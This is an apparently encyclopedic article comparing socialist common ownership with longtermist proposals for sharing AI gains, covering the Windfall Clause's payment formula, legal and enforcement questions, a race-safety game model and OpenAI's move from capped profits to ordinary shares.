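# Socialist common ownership and longtermist proposals for sharing the gains from AI

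## Ownership, income and control when machines replace labour

Socialist common ownership and longtermist benefit-sharing are two families of proposals for dividing what a highly automated economy produces. Most households get most of their income from wages. If artificial intelligence takes over much of human work, income will go instead to whoever owns the machines, and people without property will need another claim on what the machines produce. Under common ownership, a whole community owns its productive assets, decides how to use them and shares what they yield. Benefit-sharing means distributing income from AI beyond its owners, whether or not control of the technology changes.

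Socialists have argued for common ownership since the nineteenth century, at first of land, factories and railways. The proposals for sharing the gains from AI are recent, and many come from people who work on the dangers of AI or think the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. The best known is the Windfall Clause, a binding pledge by an AI firm to give away part of its profits if they reach a large share of world output.

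### Three rights in one share

Owning something usually means holding several rights over it, and these can be split among different people. For example, a nurse named Ada might own one of a robot maker's 1,000 shares. Her share gives her a right to income, so if the firm pays out $5,000 of profit, she gets $5. It also gives her a right to control, through one of the 1,000 votes when shareholders elect the directors, and a right to sell the share.

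A shareholder's rights to receive dividends, vote and sell can be separated. Suppose Ada owns a share that pays her $5 in dividends. She could sign a contract that passes every dividend to a hospital and still vote. If the share were non-voting, she would collect her $5 but have no say in the firm. If she put the share in a trust, the trustee could vote and decide when to sell while she continued to receive the dividends. A rule that barred her from selling for twenty years would not affect her income or her vote. The right to sell can determine whether a distribution of shares lasts. If a government gave every citizen a share, the poorest would have the strongest reason to sell first, and a few buyers could soon hold most of the shares.

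Even voting shareholders in large companies have little direct control. Cullen O'Keefe, who led the research on the Windfall Clause at the Centre for the Governance of AI, said in a 2019 talk that directors usually make the decisions. They are generally expected by law to serve the shareholders, but courts leave them a lot of discretion. Shareholders who dislike the result can vote the directors out or sue them. So Ada has a very small say in choosing the people who decide what the robots do, and the workers whom the robots replace have none unless they hold shares too.

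Anyone who wants to transfer ownership of AI to the public has to specify which rights they would transfer. A public fund of non-voting shares transfers only income, whereas a state takeover transfers control to ministers, who may or may not share it.

### Labour's share and capital's share

Economists divide national income between labour and capital. Workers receive the labour share for their work, and owners receive the capital share for their property, as profit, interest or rent. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, says that when the labour share falls, productivity, prices or both are growing faster than wages.

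In a hypothetical economy of 100 people, everyone works for the same wage, and ten of them also own all the capital in equal shares. Output is 100. Labour receives 60% of it, or 0.6 per worker. The ten owners split the remaining 40, so each gets 4 from capital and 4.6 in total. Then machines take over most of the work, output triples, and labour's share falls to 5%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
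| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Labour share | 60% | 5% |
| Total wages | 60 | 15 |
| Total capital income | 40 | 285 |
| Income of each of the 90 non-owners | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Income of each of the 10 owners | 4.6 | 28.65 |

Average income has tripled, from 1 to 3, but nine in ten people have lost three quarters of their income. An owner's income has risen from just under eight times a non-owner's to 191 times.

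If output is Y and labour's share is s, a non-owner receives sY/100, and an owner receives that plus (1 − s)Y/10. With output at 300, labour's share could fall to 20% before non-owners lost anything in absolute terms. At 40%, each of them would receive 1.2, double the old wage, though the gap between them and the owners would still have widened. A falling share therefore doesn't prove that workers are getting poorer. *The false panic over workers declining share of income*, from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, calls the current alarm "vastly misleading".

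The example leaves out taxes, pensions, welfare payments, unemployment and foreign ownership of the machines. If foreigners owned all the machines, every local resident would be living on 0.15. The example also assumes equal wages, whereas a real labour share can hide large gaps between workers. As econjared notes in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the share could rise simply because the highest earners were doing better while low earners fell behind. Ownership also stays fixed in the example. In practice, wealth compounds when owners reinvest their returns, as Michael Barr (2026), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, observed in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*.

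By Barr's figures, the top tenth of US households hold 59% of the country's wealth and the bottom half hold less than 3%, so wealth is spread more widely than in the example, where the top tenth has all of it. The example is closer to the US distribution of company shares. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for holdings of public stock, on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the example, the Gini coefficient for capital is 0.9, while the one for income starts at 0.36, a little more equal than in the US, and ends at about 0.86.

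Growiec and his co-authors, all economists, model how AI could push labour's share of income towards zero. They write output as Y = F(K, G(H, AI)), where K is physical capital and H is human cognitive work. A lathe or a data centre produces nothing without instructions, which people and AI supply. If AI remains a tool that people must operate, human thought stays the scarce input and labour's share settles at a stable level, however much AI there is. If AI can do every essential task unaided, human work becomes replaceable. AI capacity then grows faster than human capacity, and labour's share falls towards zero. At that point the supply of computers and robots limits growth, and their owners' share of income rises towards 100%.

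This reasoning implies the direction of change but not its timing or size. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave market structure and people's preferences unspecified, and their baseline assumes that governments do nothing and that capital stays as unequally divided as it is now. Barr also describes a milder course, in which competition turns AI into a cheap commodity that small firms and their workers can use. O'Keefe warned in 2019 against repeating the "Luddite fallacy", the prediction that a new technology will cause mass unemployment, which had been wrong every time so far.

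### How much of this has happened

In the third quarter of 2026, the pay and benefits of US employees came to 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income earned in producing the country's output, according to the Commerce Department. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Corporate profits reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Besides profit, the other 50.4% includes wear on equipment, taxes on production and the earnings of the self-employed.

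A second official series, calculated differently, gives a higher figure for labour's share. Its latest reading was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, its lowest level (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The same measure had held between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026).

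AI can explain little of the long decline in labour's share of income, because most of it came too early. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows labour's share of nonfarm business income falling from a peak of 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% at the start of 2026. The share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so roughly nine or more of the 12.5 points were lost years before anyone used a chatbot at work. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, believes that even the recent productivity gains predate AI (cited in Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*).

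Economists still disagree about the older causes of labour's shrinking share of output. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) lists weaker bargaining power, automation and changes in how business income is recorded. The last is partly a matter of bookkeeping. If a dentist who owns her practice takes a profit instead of a salary, her work is the same, but her income may be counted as capital income instead of labour income.

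The cause of the latest drop in the labour share is harder to identify. After the pandemic the share fell to 1.6 percentage points below its earlier level. The New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics post found that it followed much the same path as in earlier business cycles, and that payroll fell relative to output within industries, with shifts between industries contributing little or nothing. AI could still have played a part, since automation would also show up within industries, but nothing in the pattern requires a new cause.

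Studies of AI's effect on jobs have found mixed results. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) reviews research that found employment growth in European occupations exposed to AI, job losses in US commuting zones where firms adopted it, and only small effects on earnings and hours where chatbots spread quickly. In July 2026 Barr saw little evidence of economy-wide displacement, but some evidence that young people were finding it harder to get a first job in certain fields. Reuters reported that he was still speaking of "relatively little displacement" in November. The 49.6% is therefore poor evidence that AI has begun to move income from workers to owners on a large scale, and the case for planning ahead rests on what AI may do next.

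### Socialists, longtermists and AI safety circles

Socialism is a family of political traditions whose members hold that workers or the public should own the main means of production. Socialists have never agreed on whether that ownership should belong to the state, cooperatives or local communities, and the differences matter for AI. Nationalisation transfers a company, or part of it, to the state, whether or not workers and the public gain a say in running it. Socialisation transfers both legal title and decisions about production from private owners to workers or the public. For example, a government that seized an AI laboratory and ran it in secret would have nationalised it but not socialised it.

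Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Its supporters reason that far more people may live in the future than are alive today, and that a few present choices, perhaps including who controls advanced AI, could shape those lives for a very long time. Many longtermists belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and effort. O'Keefe, a member of that movement, presented the Windfall Clause and traced it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "common good principle", which holds that advanced AI should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. Longtermism has no theory of property, so a longtermist can be a socialist, a libertarian or neither.

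AI safety circles consist of researchers, nonprofits, funders and company staff who try to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe, through misuse or loss of human control. They are united more by this concern than by a doctrine. Many are not longtermists, since anyone who expects a disaster within ten years has reason to work on preventing it without considering distant generations. They are interested in sharing the gains partly as a safety measure. O'Keefe suggested that a credible promise to share could show rival countries that they would gain more by cooperating than by racing.

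These groups overlap, and the group a person belongs to does not reliably predict which policies they support. Some safety researchers favour public ownership of advanced AI. O'Keefe's project dealt with AI's benefits and not with who should control it, but when a moderator asked about control, he said one might reasonably think that humanity collectively should control artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work). Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, has backed a public wealth fund that would hold shares in AI companies, which people with no socialist sympathies can also support. Some academic economists who argue from neither tradition favour similar policies. Growiec and colleagues, for example, favour giving everyone a stake in capital, or a basic income funded by taxes on capital.

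An AI company's proposal to share its gains is not necessarily longtermist. In 2019 OpenAI adopted a structure under which profits above a certain level would go to its nonprofit parent. A firm might do this out of concern for future generations, but O'Keefe listed more ordinary motives for corporate giving, including publicity and better relations with government and staff.

In the example of a hundred people with an output of 300, everyone could end up with an income of 3 under at least two arrangements. All hundred could own the machines together and vote on what the machines do. Or the ten owners could keep both title and control and hand over 256.5 of their 285 every year, under a pledge or a tax. A socialist who would reject the second arrangement even if the payments could never stop objects to how those people live together, and no amount of money would answer that objection. One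 who rejects it only because ten people with all the machines might some day stop paying is concerned about trust. Longtermists who prefer the second arrangement face the same test, which is whether they would still object to public control if the public could be relied on to use it safely. The answers would help show whether the two sides want different end states or the same end state reached with different people in control.

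## The Windfall Clause: a pledge to give away extreme profits

The Windfall Clause would share an AI company's extreme profits but leave its owners in control. Its name comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom's book on AI far more capable than people. Bostrom suggested that a firm could pay profits to its shareholders as usual up to a very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and share the rest among all of humanity.

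Bostrom's colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute liked the idea but did little with it because they were unsure that company law allowed it. O'Keefe, who recalled this in the podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (Future of Life Institute, 2020), took on the legal question as an intern at the Oxford institute in the summer of 2018. The work grew into a full proposal. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) presents it as a starting point for debate and describes its authors as "not very confident" that firms ought to adopt it.

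The proposal's funders included the Open Philanthropy Project, the European Research Council, the Future of Life Institute, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and OpenAI, which was one of the most likely signatories. O'Keefe, the lead author, had taken a job at OpenAI by the time the proposal appeared.

The clause is a contract between a signatory, the firm that makes the promise, and a distributor, the body that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. A distributor with contractual rights can sue if the firm doesn't pay. American courts enforce a promise most readily when each side gives something in return, so the distributor might agree to set up charitable programmes and publicise the firm's gift. A one-sided promise can also bind if other people rely on it. For example, if a donor pledges $100,000 to a university's fundraising campaign and dies after paying two of five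 instalments, the university can claim the rest from the estate because it relied on the pledge when it continued the campaign.

### What a signatory would owe

O'Keefe and colleagues set six requirements for the payment formula. Outsiders should be able to check easily what a firm owes (transparency). The amount should depend on the size of the world economy, since a trillion dollars may be less remarkable in 2060 than today (scale-sensitivity). It should also be large enough to make a real difference to the problems AI causes (adequacy). Firms should pay small sums before they reach a windfall, so that the distributor can practice and a court can later see that the firm meant to be bound (pre-windfall commitment). A firm should always keep more when it earns more (incentive alignment), and signing should not leave it unable to compete with firms that haven't signed (competitiveness).

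"The Windfall Clause" gives an illustrative formula that works like income tax, with a higher rate on each successive band of profit. Profit means annual income before tax, and the bands are set as shares of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year.

| Profit as a share of world product | Rate on profit within the band | Total owed at the top of the band, as a share of world product | Share of all profit owed at that point |
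|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.009% | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 1.809% | 18.1% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | 46.809% | 46.8% |

The 1% rate is about what a typical large American company already gives to charity, and "The Windfall Clause" uses the word "windfall" only for profits above 1% of world product. A firm with profits of p% of world product, where p is between 1 and 10, owes 0.009 + 0.2(p − 1) percent of world product. A firm with profits of 2% of world product would owe 0.209%, or about a tenth of its profits.

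*The Windfall Clause* gives a longer example in which a firm makes $5 trillion from AI in 2060, when the OECD expects world product to be $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. The firm owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion a year. Under Bostrom's version, with a ceiling of a trillion dollars, the same firm would give away $4 trillion.

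If $488 billion were shared equally among ten billion people, each would get about $49. That would not replace anyone's wages, but the full sum could pay for a great deal of malaria prevention.

The total also depends heavily on how concentrated profits are, because the thresholds apply to each firm separately. Suppose owners receive 95% of world output, as in the hypothetical economy after machines take over most of the work. If a single firm earned all of that, it would owe 44.3% of world product. If 200 firms of equal size earned it, each would make 0.475% of world product, none would reach the 20% rate, and together they would owe 0.75%. Labour would have lost the same amount in both cases. *The Windfall Clause* presents the pledge as a measure for extreme concentration and expects other policies to deal with the rest.

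In 2018 only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, earned enough to owe anything under the formula. Apple's profits were about 0.06% of world product. Round figures for Nvidia, the chipmaker, illustrate what today's largest AI profits might imply. With $200 billion of annual pre-tax profit and a world product of $120 trillion, Nvidia would owe nothing on the first $120 billion and 1% of the other $80 billion. That comes to $800 million, or 0.4% of its profit. The 20% rate would start only at $1.2 trillion, six times the profit assumed here.

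### Why directors may sign

Shareholders might challenge a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars as a breach of the directors' duty to them. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrated on the law of Delaware, where a large share of major American companies are incorporated. Delaware courts give directors their usual wide discretion over gifts under the business judgment rule, and they accept that charitable gifts can benefit a company by winning goodwill. In his 2019 talk, O'Keefe counted seven cases in which shareholders had challenged corporate giving, and the courts upheld the gifts in all seven.

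A gift still has to be reasonable. As a guide, Delaware judges have looked to federal tax law, which lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. In the only Delaware case on the point, the two sides disagreed about whether a gift to a museum was 7% of the company's net income or more than 15%, and the court found the gift reasonable without deciding which figure was right.

A payment of $488 billion might fail that test in the year it fell due. *The Windfall Clause* argues that courts should instead judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors made it. That cost is the size of the payment times the chance of having to make it, reduced because the payment lies far in the future. The paper compares the clause to stock options. In 2005 Facebook, which investors had valued at $100 million earlier that year, granted its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg options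 that later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Judged from 2013, that was absurdly high pay for running a small company, but granting the options was probably a sensible bet in 2005.

The contract would become safer over time, because shareholders would have only about three years from the signing to challenge it. Later payments required by the contract would not count as new wrongs. A court would also hesitate to cancel the rights of a distributor that had done nothing improper. *The Windfall Clause* describes Chinese company law, which requires firms to bear social responsibilities, as seemingly even more favorable, though none of its authors was an expert in that law. It also accepts that no precedent deals with a promise of this kind and that judges might depart from the usual rules for such a novel contract.

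### How the cost changes as the windfall gets closer

To estimate the expected cost, O'Keefe and colleagues supposed that a firm in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit in 2060, 41 years later, and that it would then owe $488.12 billion every year for ever. They reduced the value of each payment by 10% for every year of waiting, which is roughly what capital costs an internet software company. If the windfall were certain, the payments would be worth

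$488.12 billion × (0.9⁴¹ + 0.9⁴² + …) = $488.12 billion × 0.9⁴¹ ÷ 0.1 ≈ $64.93 billion.

One per cent of that is $649 million. The more common method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives $1.08 billion, which is still small for a large technology company.

The Windfall Clause paper compares its figure of $649 million with the $414 million, in 2010 dollars, that the drug company Gilead Sciences gave away in 2015, the most of any American company that year. This comparison makes the clause look more expensive than it is, because Gilead's gift was for a single year, while the $649 million covers every payment the signatory would ever make. Spread over all future years at the same discount rate, it comes to about $72 million a year.

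The expected cost depends almost entirely on the probability and date of the windfall. A lab that thinks it has a 10% chance of the same windfall ten years from now would face an expected cost of $170 billion if the annual payment stayed the same. The probability is ten times higher, which multiplies the cost by 10, and 31 fewer years of discounting multiply it by another 26. That estimate is probably too low, because the world economy will be smaller in ten years than in 2060, so a $5 trillion profit would be a larger share of it and require a larger payment. With a world product of $150 trillion, the firm would owe $713.5 billion a year.

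At $170 billion, the legal argument is much weaker. The pledge would be equivalent to giving away about $19 billion a year indefinitely, and a firm would already need about $190 billion in annual taxable income to keep that within 10%. Directors of a smaller lab would have to convince a court that the pledge earned goodwill on a comparable scale. A board that had signed when a windfall looked unlikely would still be safe, because courts would judge its decision by what it knew at the time.

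A defender of the clause could reply that the firm's expected profits have grown as fast as the expected payments. The clause takes 9.8% of the windfall in both cases, either $649 million out of $6.65 billion or $170 billion out of $1.74 trillion. But that share matters more to investors who value a lab mainly for the chance that it will build artificial general intelligence, because they would be giving up nearly a tenth of the company's value. If a company's value rests on ordinary software sales, giving up a tenth of a remote prospect hardly affects its share price.

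A firm's incentive to sign therefore weakens as its chance of a windfall rises, and the firms most willing to sign would tend to be those least likely to owe anything. O'Keefe and colleagues recognised that willingness should fall in this way and called the project time-sensitive. They argued that signing could still make business sense, because it would improve relations with staff, customers and governments immediately, while the cost would come much later. A firm that made such profits without having promised anything might also face heavy taxation or seizure.

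*The Windfall Clause* gives two reasons why a promise could be both cheap for firms and valuable to the public, which some people doubt. First, people may worry less about losing their livelihoods once they know that the pledge exists, even if no payment ever falls due. This benefit depends on the public believing that the firm would pay. Second, shareholders discount a cost in 2060 almost to nothing, whereas the harm of a lasting concentration of wealth and power is nearly as bad if it starts decades from now.

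### Evasion and enforcement

A firm that owed $488 billion a year would have a strong motive to avoid paying. It might book its profits in a subsidiary that had not signed the pledge, or pay them out as dividends before the distributor could claim its share. To prevent the first, O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the whole group's profits. They argue that existing law already prevents the second, because a company can pay dividends only from what remains after its debts, including its debt to the distributor.

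The firm might also sell its AI to a company outside the agreement. Suppose the technology is worth $3 trillion, of which the clause would leave $1 trillion for shareholders. *The Windfall Clause* points out that the sale price would count as profit, so the distributor would take its part of that too, and directors who accepted less than $3 trillion would be cheating their shareholders. This safeguard works only if the price reflects the coming windfall. A firm that sold or licensed its technology several years earlier, while buyers still thought a windfall unlikely, might receive less than 1% of world product and owe very little.

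Even a clause without loopholes needs a court that can enforce it. By the time large payments fell due, the signatory would be among the most powerful organisations in the world, and *The Windfall Clause* lists bribery and threats against judges, witnesses and lawmakers among the dangers. It suggests choosing courts in countries with a strong rule of law, making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees, giving the distributor a stake in the firm, and letting the distributor use any AI that would give the firm an advantage in court. The paper admits that these measures could not remove the danger, and treats the survival of the rule of law as a problem too large for one contract to solve. In his talk, O'Keefe raised the related worry that insiders might run the company for their own benefit and leave little for shareholders or the distributor.

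A one-in-five chance of escaping the contract would be worth nearly $98 billion a year to the firm, which gives it reason to spend heavily on lawyers. The clause's drafters have to anticipate those lawyers' arguments decades ahead, on a research budget. Extra legal spending stops helping at some point, so the firm might still lose, but the clause would face far more pressure than ordinary corporate promises do.

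### Investors and managers

Investors choosing between two equally promising labs would prefer the one that had not pledged to give away part of its profits. The more public-spirited lab could then struggle to raise money and lose to its competitor. O'Keefe and colleagues called this a valid concern and suggested that a signatory could pay in non-voting shares, while selling new investors preferred shares with a prior claim on windfall profits. They added that the clause might not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably created perverse incentives.

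Larks, a former equity analyst, took up the problem in the discussion under *FHI Report*, the forum post that introduced the proposal. Larks argued that paying in shares changes little, because a company can always issue shares to raise cash or use cash to buy shares back. Exempting new shares from the clause would reassure new investors, but it would also give companies a way to escape the clause. Three founders could sign it, raise several rounds of exempt funding, and go public with the clause covering 1% of the company. O'Keefe answered that later advice favoured another design, in which the firm would issue a special class of shares at signing and place them in a trust. These shares would rank behind all others and be worth little at the time.

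Larks also thought the clause would discourage investment. A project that returns 20% before tax would return only 5% after a 25% corporate tax and a 50% clause payment, too little to attract investors. O'Keefe accepted that the clause would discourage some innovation but argued that its benefits probably outweighed the loss. However, the 50% rate applies only to profits above 10% of world product. The same project would return 11% in the band where a windfall begins.

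Three years later, in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, Larks (2023) argued that the pledge could strengthen the managers of the winning firm. A chief executive with a tenth of the shares normally controls a tenth of the profits. If the executive chose which good causes received half the profits, they would keep only 5% but direct another 50%. Many technology executives have strong political aims, so rivals would have even more reason to race, to stop an opponent from gaining so much influence. A commenter replied that O'Keefe and colleagues had proposed distributors outside the firm's control. Larks accepted the point about the design but expected managers to have great influence over how any real trust was set up, and recommended that all firms name the same beneficiaries in advance. Larks's example also assumes that the pledge's highest rate applies to all profits.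 If profits were 2% of world product, the executive would direct about a tenth of them.

### When would competing firms agree to it?

If all the leading labs signed the pledge, none of them would be at a disadvantage. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses game theory to work out when firms would want such an agreement. It starts from Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's model of an AI race. Each firm has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows the firm down, so its score is c − s, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that the world avoids a disaster, which would leave every firm with nothing.

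In the model, enmity (e) measures how much a firm minds losing, from 0, where a rival's victory is as good as its own, to 1, where it is as bad as a disaster. If the firms know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. For example, a leader that is 0.2 ahead when enmity is 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

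In Bova and colleagues' version, the winner gives away a share τ of the prize. Firms value these donations less than money they keep, though usually more than a disaster. "Donation enmity", d, measures how much less they value donated money than kept money. The pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing, which lowers enmity from e to e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd). If the leader from the example pledges half the prize and d is 0.2, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.28 and the leader raises safety from 0.4 to 0.72. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.65 despite the donation, because the lower risk of disaster more than makes up for the smaller prize.

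In the model, two firms in a moderately dangerous race face a disaster risk of about 23% without a pledge. If they pledge the whole prize before they know who is ahead, the risk falls to zero, and they prefer this to no pledge as long as d is no higher than about 0.4. More competitors or greater enmity make firms more willing to sign, because there is more danger to escape. Firms that already know who is ahead are often more willing to sign than firms that don't, but a leader so far ahead that it can win with full safety gains nothing from a pledge.

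These results rest on strong assumptions: that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, that the winner keeps its word, that no firm can earn a windfall without risking disaster, and that a disaster hurts all firms equally. An agreement among all the competitors might also conflict with competition law. When a commenter on the forum post suggested that rival firms insure one another in this way, O'Keefe expected antitrust problems.

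The model's pledges are also much larger than the one O'Keefe and colleagues proposed. Under their formula, a firm with profits of 2% of world product would give away about a tenth of those profits. Setting τ = 0.1 in the example raises the leader's safety only from 0.4 to about 0.44. A clause on the 2020 terms would therefore do little to slow a race.

Bova and colleagues call the pledge credible because firms would rarely want to withdraw from it during the race. Once the race ends without disaster, however, the winner already has the safety benefit and would be better off keeping the money. In their model, they assume that the winner pays anyway, which critics of the contract doubt.

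### Signatures and the Windfall Trust

There is no sign that any AI company has adopted the clause, though the direct evidence is several years old. In 2019 O'Keefe said his team had pitched it informally at a few places and received generally positive reactions. In the discussion of the 2023 essay, Larks knew of no firm that had both signed a Windfall Clause or something similar and set up a legally binding trust to receive the money. OpenAI's cap on investors' returns resembled the clause but was part of the company's own structure.

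The proposal has had more effect on plans for distributing the money. O'Keefe and colleagues sketched three possible distributors: a panel of experts that would fund the most effective projects for human welfare, a group of teams using AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals, and a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. The Future of Life Institute developed the idea of a trust. In late 2024, it was turning this work into a separate nonprofit, with plans for a fund in which everyone on Earth would hold a share, according to its *The Windfall Trust*. Payments would begin with the poorest people and gradually build an income floor under everyone, according to Anna Yelizarova's Foresight Institute talk, *Windfall Trust*.

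The Windfall Trust's visible work so far is research and policy advice, including the design of the fund's legal structure, investment rules and payment methods. IFOW's *Windfall Policy Atlas* describes social policies that the Trust has since collected, including worker retraining and universal basic capital, which would give everyone a stake in productive assets. Governments could adopt most of these policies without waiting for any company to sign a Windfall Clause.

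## Capped-profit companies and the fate of OpenAI's cap

OpenAI set a limit on its investors' returns in 2019, a year before O'Keefe and colleagues published the Windfall Clause. It had begun in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power, and they wanted to offer staff something like start-up shares. They chose what they called a capped-profit company, in which investors may earn only up to a fixed multiple of what they put in and a nonprofit gets any excess.

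### How the cap worked

OpenAI (2019) announced a new for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, which the nonprofit's board controlled and which employed most of the staff. Investors and employees held stakes in the partnership, with a maximum return agreed in advance. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. Any return above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

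The mission was also supposed to come before profits below the cap. Investors and employees signed an agreement that the partnership's duty to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of the company's principles, came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own a stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as whether to pay investors.

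Suppose a first-round investor paid $10 million for a right to 1% of all the profits OpenAI would ever pay out.

| Total profits paid out | 1% of the total | Investor keeps | Nonprofit receives from this stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $5 million | $5 million | $0 |
| $5 billion | $50 million | $50 million | $0 |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |
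| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion | $99 billion |

If OpenAI paid out only $500 million, the investor would lose half the money. At $5 billion the investor would make five times the original stake, still well below the cap, which takes effect only once the $10 million has returned $1 billion, as TechCrunch pointed out when OpenAI announced the plan. To grow a hundredfold, an investment has to earn 58% a year for ten years, or 26% a year for twenty. Few investors would refuse a deal because it capped returns at that level. Past the cap, though, every extra dollar would go to the nonprofit, whereas a company would never give up more than half under the Windfall Clause.

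The amount investors may keep also grows with the amount they invest. Under a cap of 100 times, a $10 billion investment would entitle them to $1 trillion before the nonprofit received any excess. A company that needs a lot of capital therefore has to set much lower multiples for the cap to matter.

### From capped stakes to ordinary shares

Later investors accepted lower caps, which they negotiated individually. According to the online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the multiple at "single digits now" in 2021. But The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise the original hundredfold cap by 20% a year from 2025. After ten years, the cap would be about 620 times the investment, and an investor below it whose stake grew by less than 20% a year would never reach it.

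In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate the business from the nonprofit. The nonprofit would have become a charity for health care, education and science, with no more power over the company than any minority shareholder. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, were reviewing the plan when OpenAI changed it in May 2025. The new plan kept the nonprofit in control but still removed the caps. Critics had petitioned California's attorney general to step in, and in a letter to him that month OpenAI (2025) replied that many of the petition's legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

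OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns). The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. Every owner now holds ordinary shares with no cap on returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. These figures imply a value of about $500 billion for the whole company.

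OpenAI's stated reason was that ordinary shares would help it raise capital and keep talented staff. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, added that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" and would grow richer as the company did. A more immediate reason was $22.5 billion of funding from the Japanese investor SoftBank, which had approved it on condition that OpenAI finish the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025).

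### What the nonprofit gave up

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), whose signatories include the former OpenAI employee Page Hedley, compares the nonprofit's stake before and after the change. Before it, the nonprofit reportedly owned about 2% of the for-profit arm, plus the right to everything above the caps. In January 2025 the press reported that the nonprofit might receive about $30 billion, then between 9% and 19% of the company. It ended up with 26% and a warrant, a contractual right to more shares. The warrant pays off if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which would take growth of nearly 17% a year. OpenAI has said only that the additional equity would be "significant".

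The value of this exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps would have let investors and staff keep $1 trillion in all, an illustrative figure because OpenAI has not disclosed the caps in force. The nonprofit would have received its 2% of the profits until they reached that limit, and all further profits after that.

| Total ever paid to owners | Old terms: 2%, then everything above the caps | New terms: 26%, without the warrant |
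|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The new terms are better for the nonprofit if the total stays below about $1.35 trillion, and the old terms are better above that. If the total could only be $500 billion or $5 trillion, the old terms would be worth more on average once the larger total had a probability above about 4%. The warrant would raise that threshold, as would looser caps. If investors had been entitled to $4 trillion, the nonprofit would do better under the new terms even with a total of $5 trillion, and the 20% annual increase would have raised the caps toward that level.

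The Foundation has gained if OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company, but it may have lost a great deal if OpenAI comes to earn a noticeable part of the world's income. OpenAI presented the cap as a way to share the value created in the second case, in which labour's share of income is also likely to have fallen furthest.

The new stake isn't certain either. The $130 billion is what the Foundation's shares were worth on paper in October 2025, and later share issues could reduce its percentage. The Foundation has to wait for dividends or sell shares to spend the money, and each sale reduces its share of future profits. It has committed $25 billion to health research and to protecting society against the risks of AI, but it gave no public timetable when it announced the commitment.

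### Conditions on control

Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. In OpenAI's case that means everyone, though the public has no vote at the company. Attorney General Kathy Jennings hired an independent financial adviser to study the recapitalization and agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted the conditions set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

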